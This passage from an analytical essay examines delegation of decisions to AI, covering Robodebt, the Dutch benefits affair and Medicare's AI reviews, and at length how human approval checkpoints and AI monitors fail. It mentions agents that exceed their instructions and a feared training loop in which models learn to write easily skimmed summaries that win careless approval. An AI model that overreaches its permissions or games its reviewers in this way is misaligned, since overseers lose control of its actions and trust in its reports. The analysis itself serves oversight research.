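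Liability gives utilities another reason to wait. Delegating decisions to AI can make it unclear whether the designer, the operator or the owner is responsible, and a company that might have to pay for a flood or a blackout will want that settled first. But the Spanish generators that fell short of their duties show that liability has little effect when nobody checks compliance and breaking a rule carries no penalty.

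Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when pressure or temperature passes a limit, whatever the main controller is doing. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions to safeguard AI-controlled equipment. Such systems can prevent a bad AI decision from becoming a disaster. They may also speed up the handover, because a manager who trusts the emergency shutdown has less reason to insist on approving each action.

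Most of these obstacles apply much less to AI that gives advice than to AI that controls equipment directly. A control room can add an AI assistant without replacing any transformers, and the assistant may not need a safety certificate if a person formally makes every decision. Staff can also start using AI before their employer has approved it, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI". An engineer who pastes a fault report into a public chatbot and follows its advice has given the chatbot some influence over the plant, and the company may have no record that this happened.

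## Public administration: benefits, procurement and government services

When a government automates decisions, it usually leaves a record in plans, contracts and, if enough goes wrong, a public inquiry, whereas a utility may have no record that its engineers rely on a chatbot. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have described how automated systems helped to harm tens or hundreds of thousands of people, even though the systems were not advanced AI.

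### Robodebt in Australia

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the government's tax records showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. In 2015 Australia began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the two to find people who had received too much. When the records didn't match, the software could spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from that. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on this "income averaging" and covered payments going back to 2010.

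A simplified example shows why averaging fails. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Averaging makes it look as if the person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, and so should have received only A$50. The software would calculate a debt of

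13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

although the person owes nothing.

Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out that using algorithms to look for overpayments was not new. But officials used to investigate the mismatches themselves, and they could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply, the averaged figure could stand. Some couldn't reply because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

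*Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected the method. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department didn't challenge these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions are published, and went on averaging everyone else's income. It had a financial reason to continue, since the government had already counted the recovered money as budget savings.

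The Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, more than four years after the Robodebt scheme began. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" had become government policy. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled to find how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

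### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration, which helps parents pay for childcare, used software to choose which claims to examine for error or fraud. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but the software didn't show why it had picked them. Unlike Robodebt, the process still relied on a person's review, but an official who knows only that a claim is high-risk may treat the score itself as evidence.

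The model affected which parents came under suspicion, but the size of their losses depended on a harsh repayment rule. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and a family's debt could reach tens of thousands of euros over several years. *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here* (Ruehl, 2026) reports that the penalties ruined some families financially and that some lost custody of their children. Many of the families came from marginalised communities. Later official counts found more than 40,000 wronged parents, though the model did not select all of them, because investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies.

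In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and a lawyer inside the tax administration advised it to compensate parents. The country's highest administrative court still accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The administration switched off the risk model in 2020, about seven years after introducing it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each wronged family.

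A modern AI agent could have requested payslips in Australia or explained a risk score in the Netherlands, but it could not have made either government follow its own lawyers' advice. Like Michigan, both governments automated to recover money or catch fraud, and neither checked whether the method was good enough.

### Plans in Albania, the Emirates and Washington

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Ruehl quotes an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, who told Deutsche Welle that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Rama is legally responsible for Diella and can presumably overrule it, but Ruehl mentions no contract that it has awarded, so it may not have made any decisions yet. Diella apparently has no operational control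 despite its title, unlike Michigan's MiDAS, which had operational control over fraud findings without any title.

The United Arab Emirates has a far larger plan. On April 23, 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said the government would judge ministers partly by how quickly they made the change.

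Most of the work so far has been preparation. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. By September officials had surveyed the government's services and set priorities but had left the use of agents to a second phase, according to TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*. The Cabinet approved the full strategy only in late November, seven months into the two-year period, Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap*. An AI assistant for government services called Mira is due in March 2027.

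Officials have not been consistent about who will be in charge. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention", while the slogan in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) is "Human leads, AI enables". Neither phrase makes clear who could stop an agent that was wrongly refusing permits, and the announcements don't include figures on how often officials overrule the agents. The government plans to expand in stages and assess performance as it goes. But a minister who is assessed on speed has a reason to remove any approval that slows the agents, unless the assessment also counts wrong decisions.

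In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, announced in April 2026 that it planned to automate 1 million hours of work a year. Ruehl notes that the agency had cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. A million hours is the work of about 500 people, at roughly 2,000 hours each per year. GSA had roughly 12,000 employees before the cuts and lost nearly 5,000 of them, so the plan would replace only about a tenth of the lost hours. The agency has to drop the rest of the work, pay contractors to do it, or ask the remaining staff to work faster, and staff in a hurry may well check the AI's output less carefully.

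A target for hours saved doesn't measure how much authority GSA will hand over, since automating forms could save more hours than automating the choice of which companies win contracts. Ruehl gives no figure for how often GSA's staff overrule its software.

### Medicare's AI-assisted reviews

In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. The pilot covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval before treating a patient. If they don't, a reviewer examines the claim afterwards and they may not be paid.

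Six private companies, one in each state, use AI to review the requests and claims. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the contractors who pay Medicare's bills follow the company's decision to approve or deny each claim. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports GAO's conclusion that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies.

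CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the design document from the agency that runs Medicare, requires each company to have a clinician with relevant expertise review every refusal, but not every approval. This is a sensible place for human review, because a wrong refusal may leave a patient in pain, while a wrong approval costs the government money. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor treats the patient anyway and Medicare denies the claim, the doctor or the patient can appeal.

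Early figures from Texas give a rough idea of how often people change the outcome. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the others, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first, or 58%, so they were clearly not accepting whatever the software proposed. But some of these requests may have succeeded because the requesting doctor sent in missing documents, without a physician overruling the software. The figures also come from one state in the pilot's first months, and they don't show how many of the remaining 16% deserved approval.

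The companies have a financial reason to refuse. CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent, but reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews. A company loses its payment for a refusal if the patient overturns it on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot and found that a poor quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%.

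Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 requests and wrongly refuses another 300, all for equally expensive treatments, and that one in ten of the wrongly refused patients appeals and wins. The company gets paid for the 1,270 refusals that aren't overturned. Even after the largest deduction, 10%, it earns the equivalent of 1,143 refusals, 14% more than if it had refused only the first 1,000. CMS audits the companies and can remove them from the programme, which may deter them more than the deduction does.

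EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The companies use their own undisclosed algorithms, and Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports a lobbyist's concern that patients in different states could therefore get different answers. The difference in refusal rates between Virtix, which covers Washington State, and the Texas company fits that concern, though doctors in the two states may also have submitted different kinds of requests.

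Patients have had to wait as well. According to figures from Senator Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days for answers to approval requests that used to take one to three. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher, Bill Curry, who spent 10 hours on the road to get one injection because the clinic first had to obtain approval. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days.

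CMS noticed many of these problems early. Between January and March it sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and suspicious patterns of refusals. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether any patient lost necessary care. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the Texas company says most approved requests get an answer the same day, and that Abe Sutton, a senior CMS official, had expected some early variation.

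A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the software worked. That default protected patients from an untested system at some cost to the government. Robodebt's default put the risk on recipients instead, who could end up with a debt if they failed to answer a letter.

### Why mistakes last longer in government

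When Knight Capital's software failed, the company lost money by the minute and stopped the software within the hour. A benefits agency can make mistakes for years without a comparable loss, and may even record them as savings. The people it serves also can't switch to another provider. A bank customer who receives a false demand for money can close the account, but Australians who needed unemployment benefits could get them only from the government. Medicare patients have a little more choice and can switch to a private Medicare plan, but many of those plans require advance approval for more treatments than traditional Medicare does.

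Errors in public administration also take a long time to discover. Someone who gets an official letter about a debt from five years ago may pay because they assume the calculation is right or because disputing it is too hard. The agency's records then show only a payment, which looks like proof that the debt was real. Even people who complain see only their own case and may not guess that a formula caused the error.

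Staff cuts can make a handover hard to avoid. Suppose an office loses 40% of its case workers but still receives the same number of claims. Each remaining worker has to finish a claim in 60% of the time it used to take. If AI cuts the time per claim by exactly 40%, the office can keep up but has no extra time to check the AI. Unlike a bank, which could turn away customers until it had hired more people, a benefits office has to decide every claim it receives, so its managers may accept a system they would otherwise have tested for another year.

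But governments face some kinds of scrutiny that private companies mostly escape. EFF could sue for Medicare's records because a law gives the public access to them, while an insurer could have kept similar records secret. Legislators can hold hearings and cut off funding, and voters can replace the legislators.

### The argument from administrative law

Long before AI existed, courts and legislatures supervised decision-makers they didn't fully understand. Legislators give power to agencies because agency staff know more than legislators do about subjects such as medicines or power stations, but those staff may pursue aims of their own. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the law that keeps such agencies in check can guide delegation to AI. Caputo focuses mainly on using AI to help govern AI, but the principles come from ordinary government work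 and apply at least as well to benefits and permits.

Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a major question. The agency has to consider the evidence and give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of afterwards. It must usually let the public comment on a new rule before adopting it. A judge can enforce these duties without knowing whether the agency's scientists are right.

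A benefits office could apply the same principles to an AI system. The legislature might let the system decide whether a claimant's earnings are below a limit but leave findings of fraud to people. Every refusal would list the evidence behind it, and the claimant could appeal to an official with the power to reverse it. The office would publish the system's rules before putting it into use, and someone with irregular work could point out that averaging a year's income makes no sense.

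This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of an AI model, just as supervising officials doesn't require seeing into their minds. In some ways software is easier to supervise than an official, because an auditor can run the same claim through it a hundred times, changing one fact each time. Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier than people to explain and correct, but he calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law is a poor fit for many of the problems AI raises.

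Language models are poorly suited to the requirement to give true reasons, because they can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how they reached their answer. Caputo hopes research into how models work will eventually reveal their reasons better than anyone can learn an official's, but benefits offices can't yet rely on such research.

Robodebt is a harder case for this argument, because Australia already had the protections. The law didn't permit the debts, lawyers said so, and claimants who appealed could win. The protections still took more than four years to stop the scheme, partly because they were designed for officials who make different mistakes in different cases. A successful appeal against one official's misjudgment reveals little about other cases, but one that defeats a formula casts doubt on every debt calculated the same way. If Australian law had required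 the department to stop using a method for everyone once the tribunal had rejected it, Robodebt might have ended in 2017.

Legal review of the Medicare pilot has been faster but has changed little so far. Four senators asked GAO in December 2025 whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO answered in May that it should have, but the pilot's reviews had already been running for four months. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. A House committee has approved a ban on funding it, and Congress could include a ban in the next spending bill. The current funding law expires on December 11.

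Congress could therefore still end the pilot, as limited delegation is supposed to guarantee. But GAO took nearly five months to answer one legal question about a programme covering 13 services. A government that moved hundreds of services to AI agents within two years would need much quicker review, or a limit on how many it could move before reviewers had caught up.

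## Third premise: whether human checkpoints work

The Texas physicians who review Medicare requests often change the outcome, but people who supervise AI agents rarely do. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a careful user might approve nearly as many. As with the loan officers who never depart from a credit score, the approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is paying attention. To find out, researchers have to plant errors and count how many people notice.

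Whether human checkpoints work matters for the premise that oversight grows more slowly than AI's authority. If reviewers miss most errors, an institution could hire one for every AI agent and still fall behind.

### Why approval may not be control

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a recommendation also takes extra effort in many offices, where approval takes one click but rejection requires a written explanation. The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

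*Approval fatigue* sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them, and it can affect even someone who doesn't trust the machine. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, but a manager who saw only the record could mistake them for growing trust and drop the checkpoint.

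Even an alert reviewer can have too little time, like the official with less than a minute for each of 500 files. Reviewers may also know too little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

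Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent's work. With a display that listed all the agent's steps, people missed small but important errors. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An office that judged the interface by speed and staff satisfaction could conclude that its oversight had improved even if its staff were no more accurate.

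### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that the supplied tests exposed, and in two it made a mistake that the tests missed, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

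In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They missed the other 43 for several reasons:

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
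|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In most of the failures, people did check the code, but their checks couldn't have exposed the mistake. Counting the checks each person ran would have made their oversight look much better than it was.

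In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their results following the first three tasks, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09. The time they spent was more informative than their confidence. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

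Knowledge of the work helped a lot. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an office would do better to choose reviewers who know benefits law than ones who know the software.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. If it holds more widely, reviewers will be least alert when a system is nearly always right, because almost every case they see follows a success.

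Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low, so the 39% can't be taken as an estimate for other kinds of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that empirical research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Researchers know much less about how well people catch errors while doing their actual jobs.

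### What people do when an agent keeps asking

Anthropic ran a larger experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session was.

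Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have read more carefully if their own databases had been at risk. But the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

Many real users avoid approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. The habit grows with experience, according to The Decoder's account of an earlier Anthropic study. New users let the agent act without approval throughout about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That can be a sensible way to supervise,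 but the interruption rate doesn't measure how much trouble they missed.

Users do push back when the request is worth reading. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some rejections may reflect taste more than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the AI reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. An agent that used to wait for a person's approval now acts unless another AI system blocks the action. Because human approval caught so little, users may not have lost much effective control. But the change shows how a weak checkpoint can speed up a handover, because a company with evidence that people approve nearly everything has a good argument for no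 longer asking them.

### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

In their August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" by gradually destroying the abilities the job requires. People who only supervise, they say, stop practising the work, lose track of what the agent is doing and start to approve by habit. AI companies may then treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next system. That system would learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval, making careless review even more likely.

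The idea builds on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others. Experiments support the claims about bias, namely that people accept a machine's wrong suggestions and agree with its answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. Research on older kinds of automation also supports the claim that people who only monitor a system lose track of its state.

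The evidence that using AI damages people's thinking is much thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they call it initial evidence, and writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. They also rely on developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration. The last step, in which training rewards careless approval, is an argument from incentives, and they call it a "potential" feedback loop.

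Some of the newer results are evidence against lasting damage. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people got better at finding defects after they saw their mistakes, and frequent users of agents did no worse than others. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so a break might reverse it. The experiments suggest that overseeing agents tires people within hours, but they don't yet show that it makes people worse at oversight over years, leaving aside the separate danger that they forget how to do the work.

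Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action within a long plan already under way. This explains why adapting to agents could be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

### Repairing weak checkpoints

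An institution could ask people to approve fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. In its model, sending 500 can be less safe, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but Anthropic's figures allow a similar calculation.

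Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day, with dangerous ones arriving evenly, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Reading all 500 catches

0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 5% ≈ 6%

of the dangerous requests. If software sends the reviewer only the 50 riskiest requests, and these include 70% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 0.7 × 17%, or about 12%. That is twice the protection for a tenth of the work, but 88% still get through. The reviewer also has to read more carefully, which is easier to ask of someone who sees 50 requests a day.

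*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains several proposals for where to put the remaining checkpoints, including review of an agent's plan before it starts and a warning before any irreversible action. The high rejection rate for plans makes plan review promising. But someone also has to check that the agent followed the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed it would.

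Limits on what a system may do don't depend on a person staying alert. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting agents take low-risk actions freely, requiring approval for risky ones and banning some outright, though nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents found that limits set in advance may not suit later situations. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also saw agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. For example, an agent with permission to edit addresses might be asked to correct one and change thousands. A limit on the number of changes per task would stop this even if nobody was watching.

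To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the institution needs evidence that doesn't come from the reviewers. A second official could decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the AI system's answer or the first official's. The institution could also plant errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose an office plants 40 errors in a month's files, and its reviewers catch 30 of them along with 60 real errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the reviewers catch about three in four, so the files probably contained about 80 real errors, and about 20 got through.

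This estimate rests on only 40 planted errors, so the number that got through could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40. The planted errors must also be realistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught the easiest defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time, so an office that planted only one of them would have got a misleading estimate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

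Reviewers also need clear authority to stop a system and a reason to use it. If an official's bonus depends on how many files they close, stopping the system costs them money even when stopping it is right. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers who don't benefit from approving the AI system's output and whose employers reward careful work. Authority isn't enough without understanding, as Knight Capital's staff discovered. Stopping a system can also do harm. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that returning a system to an earlier state works only if that state is safe. If an official halts a benefits system on payday, the correct payments stop too, so the office should decide beforehand who may halt it and how to pay claimants if that happens.

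### AI systems that help people review

The AI reviewer in Anthropic's experiment caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers and didn't get worse as sessions went on. An institution that can't hire enough careful reviewers could therefore gain a lot from AI review.

As in the invented benefits office, much of that gain disappears if the reviewing system shares faults with the system it reviews. This risk is greatest when an agent checks itself. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the coding agent to check its own code or write tests for it. Such checks can help someone who understands what the tests cover, but Dissanayake and colleagues don't regard them as an independent judgment of where the code might fail.

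People and AI systems can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the AI reviewer blocked, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. To judge a second reviewer, human or AI, an institution needs to know what share of the first reviewer's misses it catches, which can be much lower than its overall success rate.

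In an earlier test, Anthropic's AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says the reviewer can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But Anthropic's experiment seldom found careful human review, so a power company that follows this advice would still have to test its own staff.

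These results support people who expect a fast handover in one respect, because they show that asking someone to approve each action doesn't let oversight keep up with AI's authority. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never expected such approval to work. The Claude Code case also shows that a company can replace a failing checkpoint within months when it has data on every approval and can test an alternative. A benefits office has no such data and no way to test an alternative unless it deliberately arranges for both.

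### What Article 14 requires

Governments often respond to worries about automation by requiring people to oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people can't provide the oversight that most of them require, and that the policies can therefore make things worse by giving agencies a reason to use faulty algorithms and shifting the blame to the officials who are supposed to catch the errors. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

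The best-known requirement is *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, under which companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

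The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027, for systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, which include public benefits and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

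Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to measure it, and it puts most of the burden on suppliers. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a supplier must make oversight possible and tell its customers how to carry it out, but the Act barely obliges customers to do so. They must assign the job to competent people with training and authority. A benefits agency could meet that duty and still give a reviewer 500 files a day, since the Act doesn't limit workload. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, similarly criticizes the focus on suppliers for neglecting the working conditions that help cause automation bias.

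The standards will therefore largely determine whether anyone tests the oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to see whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could run an experiment, watching overseers at work and measuring how many errors they catch. The checklist is cheap but may only establish that oversight exists. To find out whether it works takes an experiment, which needs specialists and may produce results that don't apply to another office. Someone would also have to decide whether to repeat it after every software update. Langer and colleagues warn that without standards an auditor can test against, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

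The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would have done well on such a checklist. They had practised with the software, they knew that passing the tests didn't prove the code was right, and they could edit or reject anything the agent wrote. They still left 43 of 71 silent defects in place. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist gives no clear answer. For a benefits office, that experiment could use as few as 40 planted errors.

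## Fourth premise: whether a handover can be reversed

An institution can have full power to stop an AI system and still be unable to do the work without it. Suppose a benefits office plants 40 errors to test its reviewers, finds that they catch only ten, and decides that its AI system should stop issuing rulings. An administrator can switch the system off in a minute, but claims will keep arriving, and somebody will have to decide them the next morning.

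How bad the next morning is depends mostly on how many people the office has kept. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each working day and a caseworker can decide 25, so the office employed 400 caseworkers before the handover. It has since cut them to 100. With the AI off, unfinished claims pile up at 7,500 a day. If the office can hire and train 30 caseworkers a month, or about 1.43 per working day, it gets back to 400 after ten months. By then the backlog is

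25 × 300² / (2 × 1.43) ≈ 790,000 claims

which is almost 16 weeks of work for the full staff. If the office had kept 200 caseworkers, the backlog would have peaked at about 350,000. It grows with the square of the number of missing staff, because a bigger shortage does more damage each day and also takes longer to fill.

### Obstacles besides missing staff

The example assumes that the office can find people to hire, which is realistic while other employers still need the same skills. If every state handed its unemployment appeals to AI, experienced referees would retire or move to other work. An office that wanted 300 referees would then have to train beginners, with few experts left to teach them.

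The work also changes after a handover. An office that used to take 30 days over a ruling might promise one within the hour, and landlords and courts might come to rely on that speed. Legislators might write more complicated rules because software can easily apply them. The office might scrap the screens where staff entered decisions. A referee who came back after five years would then have a different job to do. Stock exchanges are an extreme case, since no trading floor could handle the number of orders that software now sends.

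A company that goes back to human work while its competitors keep using AI also loses ground to them. Suppose a lender's AI system handles a loan application for $5 and its staff need $50. On 100,000 applications a year, reverting costs an extra $4.5 million, and customers wait longer for an answer. Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues all rely on this competitive pressure in their arguments. The pressure is much weaker if a regulator makes every lender revert at once, and it hardly applies to a benefits agency, which has no competitors. The agency would instead struggle to fund the change, because the legislature has probably already spent the savings from using AI.

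### How skills fade

Mitchell and colleagues build on Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* when they argue that oversight weakens the overseer. Bainbridge discusses industrial plants where a machine handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Operators who only watch the machine lose the fine timing that manual control requires, so an experienced operator may become a beginner again. Yet operators have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual.

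They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who responds to an alarm has no time for this. A referee who suddenly took over 300 half-finished appeals would have a similar problem, because they wouldn't know which claimants had already sent their payslips.

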